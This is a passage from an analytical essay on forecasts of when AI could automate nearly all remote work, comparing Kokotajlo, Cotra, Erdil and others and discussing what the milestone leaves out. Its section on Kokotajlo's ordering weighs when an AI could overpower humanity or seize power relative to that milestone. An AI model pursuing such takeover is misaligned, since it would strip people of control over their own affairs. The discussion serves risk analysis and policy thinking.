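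Today's speed-up may be much smaller than 2. Kokotajlo regards 1.04, the low end of what METR measured, as something like a lower bound. Starting from 1.04, the same calculation gives spring 2030. The forecast therefore depends less on how useful AI is now than on whether its usefulness keeps growing exponentially. The evidence for that growth comes largely from surveys of Anthropic's employees, whose median or average estimate of the speed-up rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. People who work at AI companies may well exaggerate.

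The gap between the earliest and latest medians has roughly halved, from 36 years to about 17, mostly because Erdil's median moved earlier. The 17-year figure uses the automated coder date as Kokotajlo's median and assumes Erdil hasn't changed his since April 2025. FutureSearch charted forecasts of AI that automates most purely cognitive work and found that most forecasters moved to earlier dates between 2023 and early 2025. Several moved later during 2025, and everyone who updated between January and April 2026 moved earlier.

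FutureSearch warns that good forecasters shouldn't be able to predict the direction of their next revision, because if they expect to move their date earlier next month, they have reason to move it now.

### How much computing power is enough

In 2023 Kokotajlo and Cotra both used models based on computing power. Kokotajlo's estimate of how much AI would need was several powers of ten lower than Cotra's, partly because he had lost confidence in comparisons with the human brain.

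This matters a great deal because AI companies were still spending little compared with what they could afford. They could train much bigger models by buying more of the chips that already existed, and forecasters call this room for quick growth a compute overhang. Cotra expected a single training run to cost tens of billions of dollars within three or four years. After that, growth would be slower because it would require more data centres, chip factories and machines to equip them. Kokotajlo thought AI would more likely than not reach the milestone before the overhang ran out, while Cotra put the chance at about 25%. If AI doesn't reach it by then, the milestone could come many years later, even if it takes only slightly more computing power than Kokotajlo thought.

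Erdil expected training runs to reach 10^28 to 10^30 operations in five to ten years and then to grow much more slowly. He doubted that even 10^30 would be enough for AI to replace people at most tasks. In his median scenario, AI might win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad after five years, and AI labs might each earn around $30 billion a year after ten.

Those parts of his scenario came true earlier than he predicted. A commenter pointed out in early 2025 that OpenAI had earned $4 billion in 2024, and that if revenue kept tripling it would reach about $30 billion in 2026, not 2033. AI systems also reached the gold standard in July 2025. Erdil accepted that AI had been more useful than he expected, but said its ability to plan and to stay coherent over long pieces of work had improved roughly as he had predicted, so he shortened his median by a quarter at that point rather than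 by half or more.

Cotra and Erdil also disagreed about how well this kind of model had done in the past. Cotra thought Moravec, who forecast AI from the growth of computing power, was "looking super good". Erdil replied that Moravec had predicted in 1988 that AI would match the brain around 2010. If that happens in 2037 instead, it will have taken 49 years rather than 22. Erdil admitted he knew the prediction only second-hand.

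### Short training, long tasks

In 2023 forecasters disagreed about whether AI would need far more computing power to learn tasks with slow feedback. Someone running a company, for example, may wait months to learn whether a decision was good, whereas someone balancing a broom can tell within a second whether it is falling. If AI has to practise whole projects to learn such tasks, each training example is very long and takes correspondingly more computing power.

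Kokotajlo thought it would be enough to add a little training on long tasks to a lot of training on short ones. His example was 100 trillion predictions of what comes next, plus 100 million tasks lasting a million seconds (about 12 days) each. If each prediction counts as one second, the predictions total 10^14 seconds and the long tasks add another 10^14, which only doubles the compute. In Cotra's original medium case, the average example was 10,000 to a million seconds long, which would multiply the compute by 10,000 to a million compared with one-second examples.

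By the time of the dialogue, Cotra had mostly adopted Kokotajlo's view. Agents have since learned to do much longer programming tasks, as he expected, but they still struggle with many other kinds of long work.

### Learning something new

Cotra was more worried about how well AI learns in use. Human brains evolved for hunting antelope, yet people can learn to run a company. She saw nothing like this in language models. GPT-3 had already learned English and French from its training text, so when people praised it for learning to translate from a couple of examples, the examples had only shown that the task was translation.

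She compared the AI she expected to a grizzly bear, which is born with an instinct for catching salmon. The AI would be excellent at coding because developers had trained it specifically for that, but it would have awkward gaps elsewhere. She thought it could still greatly speed up AI research. Kokotajlo largely agreed but expected developers to deal with the gaps sooner.

Erdil expected a long wait, and one of his main reasons was that models learn poorly. He mentioned reports that GPT-4 played tic-tac-toe badly even though it could do much harder things, and he thought similar surprises would arise when firms tried to replace people throughout the economy.

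These gaps matter more for the remote-work milestone than for AI research. A company can train an AI specifically for coding, but automating 99% of remote jobs means covering thousands of different jobs, many too small to justify their own training. An AI that learns slowly would automate those small jobs late unless automated researchers first found a way to make it learn faster, as Kokotajlo roughly expects them to.

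### How much to allow for trouble

Cotra and Erdil thought Kokotajlo's dates left too little room for Hofstadter's law, which holds that everything takes longer than you expect, even when you take the law into account. Erdil would normally multiply a forecast to allow for unexpected problems, which adds more time to longer forecasts.

Kokotajlo replied that the law applies to plans, because people who imagine a series of steps tend to forget what can go wrong. He said nobody similarly halves the slope of a steady trend, such as the trend in solar panel prices, to be safe. He could easily imagine AGI arriving in 2025, and because that scenario was a kind of plan, he had doubled the wait to get 2027. He didn't think it was reasonable to add another 15 years for the same reason.

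Extrapolating a trend is a good way to forecast the milestone if the trend measures the right thing. No trend directly measures how much of a remote worker's job AI can do, so forecasters who extrapolate computing power or test scores still have to guess what level is enough. That guess can be wrong even if the trend is smooth.

Cotra argued that when the question is whether something will take four years or longer, almost any doubt is a reason to expect longer. Erdil asked why this wouldn't also apply to twenty years. She answered that there are many more examples of large, society-wide changes happening over twenty years than over four.

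She also noticed that she and Kokotajlo were close in one respect. Forecasts of 50% and 25% differ by only about one bit of evidence, and a forecaster can easily find that much evidence without being able to prove that it counts.

Kokotajlo's colleagues still adjust their model's forecasts toward later dates. In the AI Futures Project's August update, Eli Lifland set his date later than the model's to allow for possible mistakes in the model and shortages of training data. Brendan Halstead lowered the model's 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 to 60%, and its nearly 90% chance by 2035 to 80%.

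### A scenario with numbers attached

In the dialogue *AI Timelines*, Kokotajlo sketched six steps to superintelligence and asked how likely AGI by 2027 would seem after each one. The table gives the three participants' answers.

| What has happened | Due | Kokotajlo | Cotra | Erdil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | Late 2023 | 50% | 20% | 6% |
| A better model than GPT-4 can read a screen, click and type | Early 2024 | 50% | 28% | 6% |
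| Developers turn it into a general agent that works in the background | Mid-2024 | 65% | 37% | 12% |
| A bigger model with a better scaffold plays some games well at first try | Early 2025 | 70% | 50% | 15% |
| Millions of people treat it as a coworker, and AI researchers are about twice as productive | Mid-2025 | 90% | 75% | 30% |
| AI does nearly all the work of AI research at one company | Early 2026 | 95% | 87% | 95% |
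| Superintelligence | Late 2026 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A few years later, Kokotajlo revisited the scenario and judged that the world had roughly reached the coworker stage, a few months late. This counts somewhat in his favor, since Erdil had treated each early step as only weak evidence. But all three found the wording vague, and Kokotajlo was judging his own scenario.

Erdil's jump from 30% to 95% was less of a concession than it looks, because he had read the fifth step as saying that AI was running the whole lab. He said that if AI were doing only the research, his estimate would be far below 95% and might barely rise from 30%. He could believe in an AI that does everything, but found it harder to believe in one that automates research and still can't do the company's other jobs, which is close to what Cotra expected.

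### Erdil's case for the 2040s

Erdil argued in 2025 that people who expect AI to do all remote work within a few years are extrapolating a trend without saying which one. No test measures progress towards that milestone. Workers' share of US income has changed so slowly that extrapolating it puts the milestone a century or more away. He thought revenue was the most reliable guide, and he used Nvidia's because the company sells chips to nearly everyone in the industry and publishes its results every quarter.

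He then estimated the revenue that would correspond to full automation. Workers receive about 60% of US GDP, and Dingel and Neiman estimate that jobs people can do from home account for 46% of wages, so those jobs pay about $7.4 trillion a year. The US is about a quarter of the world economy, so the worldwide figure would be around $30 trillion. He lowered it to $20 trillion because other countries have fewer such jobs.

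If Nvidia's revenue kept growing exponentially, it would reach $20 trillion in seven or eight years. But since early 2023 it had grown roughly linearly, adding about $20 billion of annual revenue each quarter. At that rate, reaching $20 trillion would take 250 years, which Erdil considered far too pessimistic. He chose a path in between, where the growth rate falls by about 30% each time revenue doubles.

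If revenue has to double seven times and the first doubling takes a year, the total is seven years with no slowdown. With Erdil's slowdown, each doubling takes about 1.4 times as long as the one before, and the total is about 26 years. His median of 20 years is between the two. He gave about a 30% chance of full automation within ten years, an outcome that would require growth to continue with hardly any slowdown.

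He used the internet as a precedent. Internet companies' revenue doubled every year in the 1990s, from under $1 billion to $800 billion. Since 2000, it has doubled at most twice after inflation.

A second estimate gave a similar date. If chip prices keep falling at the current rate, $10 trillion a year would buy about 10^26 operations a second in 20 years, roughly ten times the computing power of all human brains. The estimate relies on his view that AI would at first need at least as much computing power as the people it replaces.

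The main threat to this forecast is a software-only singularity, in which AI automates AI research and progress speeds up enormously without many more chips. Erdil thought a researcher's job was about as messy as other remote work, so AI wouldn't automate it much earlier. He also thought research depended on experiments, which need chips and data no matter how many researchers there are. He added that many useful improvements only work on very large models, so nobody can find them with small experiments. He gave about a 10% chance that, sometime in the next decade, algorithmic progress would speed up tenfold for at least a few months while the stock of chips no more than doubled.

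### Replies to Erdil

In the best-known reply, a critic on an online forum said Erdil's model leaves out AI that is much faster and cleverer than people. The critic argued that technology would surely advance much more slowly if everyone's brain ran 50 times slower and the cleverest person alive were only as clever as today's average person. The critic concluded that millions of AI workers that are far cleverer than us and think 50 times faster should make technology advance much faster.

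The critic also thought companies would automate remote work unevenly. They can already pay more to run AI at over ten times its normal speed. If speed is valuable in AI research, they will use fast, expensive AI there long before they automate bookkeeping. By the time AI is doing everyone's remote job, it may already be far better than people, in which case the average worker's output is a poor guide to when AI will reach this milestone.

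Another commenter defended Erdil on one point. His article is about the moment when AI first does all remote work, and he doesn't expect AI to be much faster or cleverer than people by then. He does expect explosive growth afterwards. The dispute is therefore mostly about whether much more AI research effort helps when the number of chips stays the same. It resembles the argument about Barnett's σ, and the evidence is just as thin. Defenders of Erdil's view can argue that chips and researchers are both needed. The second commenter asked why anyone should think that today's companies happen to have just enough researchers that adding more would help little.

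Erdil had also argued that AI wasn't especially productive, because it earned only about $10,000 a year per H100-class chip, close to the world's average income per person. The critic replied that this figure mostly reflects the price of chips. As long as companies can rent a chip for about $2 an hour, competition will keep their revenue per chip near that price, even if the AI running on it is very useful. This seems right, and it makes revenue per chip a poor measure of what AI can do.

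The choice of $20 trillion is also likely to make Erdil's dates too late for the 99% question, though nobody knows by how much. That question is about when the work becomes automatable, while $20 trillion is what people now earn for doing it. AI revenue would reach that figure only after firms had adopted AI almost everywhere, and only if they paid about as much for AI as for people. An AI that could do all the work for a tenth of the price might meet the milestone while bringing in a small fraction of $20 trillion.

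Revenue growth has also held up better than he expected. The AI Futures Project reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue has grown about tenfold a year for several years, though its forecasters now expect five- to sevenfold growth. They also use revenue to estimate when the automated coder will arrive, but they use the leading AI developer's revenue rather than Nvidia's.

A third commenter on the forum thought the disagreement with Erdil was smaller than it looked. They put the chance of full automation of remote work within ten years at 65–70%, compared with Erdil's 30%, and thought many of the same actions made sense in either case. The commenter expected a larger difference over the next three years, putting the chance of AGI in that period at 25–30% and thinking that Erdil's estimate was probably very low.

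### Forecasts for similar milestones in 2026

Scott Alexander, on Astral Codex Ten, put the chance that AI will be able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs at 25% by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. In the scenario he considers most likely, this happens in 2031. He thinks AI is already clever enough for most of this work but gets confused, makes things up and doesn't take enough initiative. The milestone could arrive sooner if AI speeds up AI research, and later if chips run short around 2028 or if AI can't learn on the job without relying on clumsy notes to itself. His forecast assumes no nuclear war and no international pause.

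The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its panel of experts in April and May 2026. The median expert forecast 2050 as the year AI would beat the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, and the median superforecaster (someone with an unusually good forecasting record) forecast 2047. Both dates assume that such an AI arrives before 2100. The panel's median estimate of that probability was 80%, so the chance of having it by 2050 is roughly 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. Without that assumption, the median date would be later than 2050.

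Alexander's date is 16 years earlier, but the AI he forecasts could leave out a tenth of all jobs and wouldn't have to beat the best workers at any of them. Some of the gap must also come from differences between the forecasters. The institute has said that recent test results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | What AI has to be able to do | Median |
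|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | April 2026, slightly earlier since | Replace an AI company's human software engineers | Mid-2028 |
| Cotra | Early 2025 | Roughly the remote-work milestone | About 2031 (inferred) |
| Alexander | 2026 | 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 2034 |
| Erdil | April 2025 | All remote work, fully automated | About 2045 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | Spring 2026 | Beat the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2047, if before 2100 |
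| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | Spring 2026 | The same | 2050, if before 2100 |

Some people now think the milestone could be very close. In November 2026 the commentator Zvi wrote in *AI #195* that AI capable of all remote work might or might not arrive within a year if current trends continue. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* raises its estimate of the chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to a little under 30%. The main reason is progress on very large programming tasks whose results are easy to check. Most remote jobs include work that is hard to check, so this progress is weaker evidence about the 99% question than about AI research.

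### What to look for by 2028

Kokotajlo and Erdil once looked for a single event that would settle their disagreement. Kokotajlo has ideas for machine-learning experiments but doesn't write code. He expected that within about four years AI would replace the engineers he would need, while he designed the experiments and interpreted the results. Erdil thought this probably wouldn't happen within 15 years. Redwood Research's findings suggest that Kokotajlo is likely to be right, or close to it, though this event would mainly test programming.

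A better test of Kokotajlo's view is what happens after AI automates coding. His account would look right if an AI company could do without its human engineers by about mid-2028 and AI then became good at unrelated remote jobs within a year or so. A severalfold acceleration in AI research without a similar increase in chips, which Erdil considers unlikely, would also support his account.

Cotra's 2023 view is consistent with AI writing nearly all the code at AI companies while still being a poor accountant or project manager. She would also expect progress to slow once companies can no longer multiply their spending on training. She has already seen some of this unevenness. In early 2025 she said she had expected AI to book flights and do simple shopping before it could do hour-long programming tasks, but the programming came first. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines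 in 2026?* counts AI's continuing trouble running a business among the evidence.

The clearest support for Erdil's forecast would be if the growth rate of AI revenue fell by something like 30% with each doubling, while AI kept needing people for long or unfamiliar work. If revenue instead more than doubles every year until the end of 2028, the slowdown he forecasts will be hard to defend.

The participants in the dialogue also agreed on one test of learning. An AI would practise on platform games and visual novels, then be given a first-person shooter, a kind of game it had never seen. If it played decently after about an hour, Erdil would move substantially towards Cotra's dates. Very strong learning of this kind would move Cotra to dates like Kokotajlo's.

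Since August 2026, the AI Futures Project's forecasts have assumed that AI progresses as fast as is technically feasible. If governments or companies deliberately slowed AI development, missing Kokotajlo's 2028 date would not show that his forecast was wrong.

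## What the milestone leaves out

A childcare worker, a judge or an AI safety regulator would learn very little from even a correct date for the remote-work milestone. Childcare workers and judges mostly work in person, and an AI could become dangerous while it still fails at many remote jobs. The definition also leaves out abilities that no employee has, unpaid work, and jobs that don't exist yet.

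### In-person work that needs little dexterity

The milestone leaves out many jobs that are mostly mental, such as teaching, preaching and judging. Robots' limited dexterity is a good reason to forecast plumbing separately, but these jobs don't take much dexterity. Korinek and colleagues count 62.4% of US workers in management, professional, sales and office occupations, while people could do at most 37% of US jobs from home. So at least a quarter of the workforce has a mostly mental job that the milestone doesn't cover. Some of these workers, such as nurses, also need skilled hands. Many of the others work in person because their pupils, patients or customers want them there.

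Simon Friis and James Riley asked 2,357 American adults which occupations AI should be allowed to take over. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace*, participants rated a sample of 940 occupations twice, first for current AI and then for an imagined AI that did the job better and more cheaply than people. Support for automation rose from 30% of occupations to 58%. Support didn't rise for a small group that includes clergy, childcare workers and therapists, because respondents thought using AI there was wrong however good it was.

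Many therapists see their clients by video and so have fully remote jobs. An AI that matched their performance would count towards the 99% even if most clients refused to talk to it.

It is less clear whether people act on such views. In *Struggle Premium* (2026), 72.9% of respondents said they would pay more for human-made creative work than for AI-made work. *Creative destruction* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) tested this with real money. Amateurs and creative professionals designed simple computer games with an AI coding agent, and an AI designed others alone by sending the same agent a single message. In the first study, buyers were willing to pay an average of 47 cents for an AI-designed game and 37 cents for an amateur's. The professionals' games also sold for less than the AI's. Across the studies, telling buyers who had designed each game did not measurably change the AI's lead,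 which was 6.8 cents when they didn't know and 6.0 cents when they did.

Playing a game for a minute, without ever meeting its designer, is a weak test of whether parents want a human teacher. In *What will be scarce?*, the economist Alex Imas describes an experiment in which people bid for art prints. Being the only copy added 44% to the value of a human-made print but only 21% to an AI-generated one. He also cites Starbucks, which tried to run its cafés with fewer workers and more automation, decided that this was a mistake and began hiring more baristas per store. But its chief executive also credited ceramic cups and better seats, so the seats may have mattered more to some customers than the baristas did.

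People can also prefer to receive human replies even when AI replies get higher ratings. In *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026) asked people to imagine painful events, such as arriving to visit their father and learning that he had died in his sleep. Participants then chose a reply from one of two accurately labelled decks, "HUMAN" or "AI". They preferred the human deck, but those who chose the AI's replies rated them as better and felt more heard. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* describes an earlier experiment in which AI replies lost their advantage once people believed an AI had written them. When the labels in that experiment were accurate, people felt equally heard by human and AI replies.

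Workers tend to make a similar distinction. In *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025), they welcomed automation for 46.1% of their tasks, and some of those who resisted it feared losing the "human touch" or control over decisions. In *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?* (2026), workers associated the tasks least exposed to AI with meeting people, building relationships and noticing emotions. Workers have an interest in protecting their jobs, however, and clients and employers will make most decisions about what to automate.

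Some persuasion is done remotely, and AI is already very good at that kind. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared AI with people, including professional canvassers and world championship debaters, in 18,978 typed conversations. The AI was reliably more persuasive than the experts, and more than three times as effective as canvassers from a UK fundraising firm at raising money for Save the Children. But canvassers who are typing can't use their voice, their facial expressions or the awkwardness of refusing someone on the doorstep, so the experiment doesn't show who would be more persuasive face to face.

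The law also reserves some roles for people. A court could let an AI draft every judgment and still need a human judge to sign it. How long that rule lasts depends little on what the AI can do. It might last for decades after AI could decide cases as well as a judge, or a parliament could repeal it within a year.

Defenders can reply that the milestone measures ability, and that a client's wish for a human isn't a failing of the AI. This reply works for the judge and the video therapist, but less well when physical presence is part of the job. If a hospice worker's job includes sitting with a dying patient, an AI on a screen would be providing a different service.

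Borretti argues more harshly, in *Our Servants Will Do That For Us*, that people stress their human qualities when selling their own work but want other people's work to be "cheap, fast, and convenient". The game experiment supports this claim, while the empathy experiments are some evidence against it. A preference for human providers will probably protect some jobs, but surveys are likely to overstate how many.

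### Effects that come before full coverage

AI companies don't try to automate all remote jobs at the same pace. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that the companies' plan is "to automate the AI research first so they can go faster". Redwood Research expected that by the end of 2026 AI would succeed about half the time at programming tasks that take a person years or even decades, if the results are easy to check and the task needs little originality. The same AI might still be a poor tutor or project manager.

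In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra measures automation by how much output a field would lose if people stopped working in it. Farming would lose 100%, because tractors would sit idle. "Adequacy" is the point when the loss first drops below 100%. At "parity", removing the AI would slow the field more than removing the people. At "supremacy", output would rise if the people left, much as a chess program gains nothing from a human partner.

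Cotra thinks AI research is close to adequacy and might have passed it. She expects parity perhaps a couple of years later and supremacy within another year. At parity, AI research would in effect have millions of researchers instead of thousands, although people would probably still be better at many important parts of the work. AI progress could then become much faster even if AI couldn't do all of an AI researcher's job, let alone 99% of everyone else's.

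One reply is that the largest effects do need nearly complete automation. On his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky accepted that the changes he forecast would require extreme levels of automation, because a sizeable set of tasks that only people can do would slow everything down. This bottleneck argument is a good one for growth in the whole economy, but it is weaker for a single AI company, whose staff can drop everything else and work on the few tasks that AI can't do.

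### Kokotajlo's ordering

The danger of a takeover may not wait for full coverage either. After the publication of *AI Timelines*, a reader complained that people sometimes assume AI will be able to do 99% of tasks before it has killed everyone, "without realizing they're assuming anything". Kokotajlo answered in a comment with the order he expected:

1. AI could do 99% of the tasks of 2023 that people can do remotely.
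2. AI could overpower humanity.
3. AI could do 99% of all the tasks of 2023, including physical ones.
4. AI actually does 99% of them.

He guessed that the first three would happen in the same year, and possibly in the same month.

Most of this order follows from the definitions. AI can't be doing tasks it isn't able to do, so the fourth event has to come after the third. If 34% of all tasks are remote, as Barnett estimated, an AI that fails at 1% of all tasks can fail at no more than about 3% of the remote ones, so the third event nearly implies the first. Only Kokotajlo's placement of the ability to overpower humanity is a real prediction.

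Kokotajlo put the ability to seize power after the remote tasks because he thought it would probably take a general-purpose agent capable of very difficult, original research, and such an agent could presumably do remote work too. This is the weakest step in his argument. An AI might be very good at research, hacking and planning but bad at transcribing music or editing video, and it wouldn't need those skills to seize power. An AI like the one Cotra described in 2023, excellent at coding but with gaps elsewhere, could take over before the milestone. Kokotajlo could answer that an AI so good at research would soon fill its own gaps. If he is right, the order matters little, since the two events would be only weeks or months apart. If filling the gaps takes years, a forecaster waiting for the milestone would miss the start of the most dangerous period.

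His reason for putting the takeover ability before physical tasks is stronger. He thought overpowering humanity wouldn't require the sophisticated robots that physical work does. In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra likewise finds it plausible that AI could take over and keep control while people still do key physical jobs for it. Lee, in his debate with her, said a society of people who take orders from an AI was theoretically possible, but hoped people wouldn't put up with it. The ability to take over also depends on how well people defend themselves, which no list of tasks can measure.

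Kokotajlo's timing is much more doubtful than the order of events he predicts. Robots in 2026 still failed at most tasks they hadn't trained for, so the automation of physical work could follow that of remote work within a month only if AI solved this problem extraordinarily fast. If Lee's dates are right, the order could still hold, but decades would separate the first event from the third.

Kokotajlo allowed more time for the last event, because companies would need more chips, factories would have to build robots, and many employers would keep their staff. But he expected AI research to go from automatable to automated in about one day. A commenter called that "wildly optimistic" and said that employment law alone would take six months in most places and that a decade was more realistic. Another commenter pointed out that Kokotajlo had meant only AI research, where AI would already be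 doing most of the work by then. Cotra expects regulation, habit and physical shortages to delay adoption inside the AI industry by a couple of years at most.

### Replacing workers one for one

An AI "drop-in remote worker" wouldn't have to keep human hours or run as a single copy. An accountant works about 2,000 hours a year. An AI working at her speed without a break would work 8,760 hours, more than four accountants do, and her firm could run hundreds of copies of it for a single night.

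Suppose a firm receives 50,000 invoices a year and each takes three minutes to check. Its accountant checks only a sample, because checking them all would take her 2,500 hours. If the firm runs 250 copies of an AI, they can check every invoice in ten hours. Hardly any firm employs a person to check every invoice, so this work doesn't appear in a list of jobs, and a test of whether AI can replace the accountant would miss it.

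The persuasion experiments show how much this can matter. The AI's advantage came from producing a lot of information quickly. When the researchers restricted it to human speed and human-length messages, experts could match it after coaching. A strict one-for-one comparison would have ended in a tie, even though the AI is considerably more persuasive without those limits, which is how people would actually encounter it. Conlon and Schwardmann suspect that the AI in their games also won partly by having more ideas. Its one message to the coding agent averaged 235 words, while professionals wrote 89 words per game in total and amateurs wrote 60.

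Copies could also share what they learn. A firm that takes on 1,000 new clerks has to explain its filing rules to each of them, but one explanation could be enough for 1,000 copies of an AI. At the moment this is only partly true. Cotra lists learning on the job and flexible long-term memory among the abilities in which AI agents still lag behind people, so sharing mostly means copying written notes or waiting for developers to train a new model. Confidentiality also limits sharing, since a client won't want its accounts used to improve a competitor's bookkeeping. And if a shared lesson is wrong, all the copies will make the same mistake at once.

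Defenders can say that the milestone only has to mark when AI is good enough, and that economists can then work out how many copies there will be. Barnett's model does this by multiplying the number of remote workers by a thousand or more. That accounts for the amount of work, if there are enough chips, but the model still treats the AI as many ordinary employees, so it leaves out the advantages of speed and shared learning.

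Running more copies of an AI can't always make up for an ability it lacks. Cotra thinks that if giant teams of today's agents took over all AI research, they would probably get stuck within weeks. But for work that splits easily into small pieces, such as checking invoices, AI could outperform a whole accounting department before it could do any one accountant's job. In that case, the milestone would be reached only after the change it is meant to mark.

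### Unpaid work and jobs that don't exist yet

A forecast that counts only paid jobs leaves out much of what people already use AI for. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz et al., 2026) cites research showing that more than 70% of ChatGPT conversations have nothing to do with work. The forecast also leaves out tasks that professionals are paid for but people often do themselves, such as filling in a tax return, booking a family holiday, arguing with an insurer or helping a child with homework.

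Wheeler and colleagues surveyed 289 American adults who had used AI before, covering 45 possible uses in nine areas of life. Respondents were most willing to hand over tasks in communication and travel, and less willing in physical health, mental health and professional work. People who worried that automating an activity would make it less fulfilling wanted less automation. In written answers, many respondents were happy for AI to do much of a task as long as they stayed involved or had the final say.

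The milestone doesn't count the hours AI saves people on unpaid errands, and neither does GDP. Defenders can reasonably answer that the definition still covers the ability, since an AI that can do a travel agent's job can also book a family holiday. Cooking, cleaning and lifting a toddler into the bath need a body, so a milestone based on computer work leaves them out. Other unpaid activities aren't chores, and a father who reads his daughter a bedtime story doesn't want an AI to do it for him, however well it reads.

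The milestone also leaves out jobs that don't exist yet. About 40% of American workers farmed in 1900, and fewer than 2% do now. A forecast made in 1900 of when machines could do most existing jobs would not have covered programmers or physiotherapists. Imas argues that people who worry about AI mistakenly treat today's jobs as the only ones. He cites research that attributes over 75% of such shifts between industries to people wanting different things as they get richer, and about a quarter to changes in relative prices.

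Imas expects richer people to spend more on what he calls the relational sector, which includes care, teaching, hospitality and craft, because the person doing the work is part of what they are buying. He doesn't claim that workers will keep their share of income, and he is more worried about poorer countries that depend on making standard goods for rich ones. His forecast depends on buyers caring who does the work, and the game experiment suggests they may care less than he expects.

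The defenders' best reply is that AI is more adaptable than a tractor, which couldn't do office work when farm jobs disappeared. An AI that can do 99% of today's varied remote jobs could probably do most new ones too, if it learns quickly. The 2023 list may therefore be a fair guide to future remote work but a poor guide to jobs in which people pay for human company.

### Which decisions the milestone helps with

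The definition works best for decisions about remote work itself. A company considering a ten-year contract with a call centre, a student choosing between auditing and nursing, and a government whose country exports office services all have good reason to follow forecasts of the milestone. It is tied to work that employers already pay for and know how to judge, and AI that could write software but not do other remote work would fall short of the 99% threshold. But the student should also look at earlier signs, because firms can stop hiring juniors years before AI can do a junior's whole job.

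The milestone is misleading about the workforce as a whole. A childcare worker who reads that AI will soon do "99% of jobs" may worry much too early. A finance ministry that uses the milestone's date to forecast income tax will overestimate how fast revenue falls, and would learn more from data on what firms have automated and how quickly robots are improving.

For safety decisions, the milestone could easily come too late. Cotra says developers shouldn't wait for a self-sufficient AI population before they put alignment and control measures in place, and the same reasoning applies to an AI that can do nearly every remote job. She expects weaker versions of her milestone to be more useful to policymakers, such as ones based on how many people an AI population would still need and whether those people would need any expertise. Regulators could also directly track how well AI does AI research,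 hacking and persuasion. If a law required safety tests only once AI could do 99% of remote jobs, the first system tested might already have spent a year helping to build its successor.
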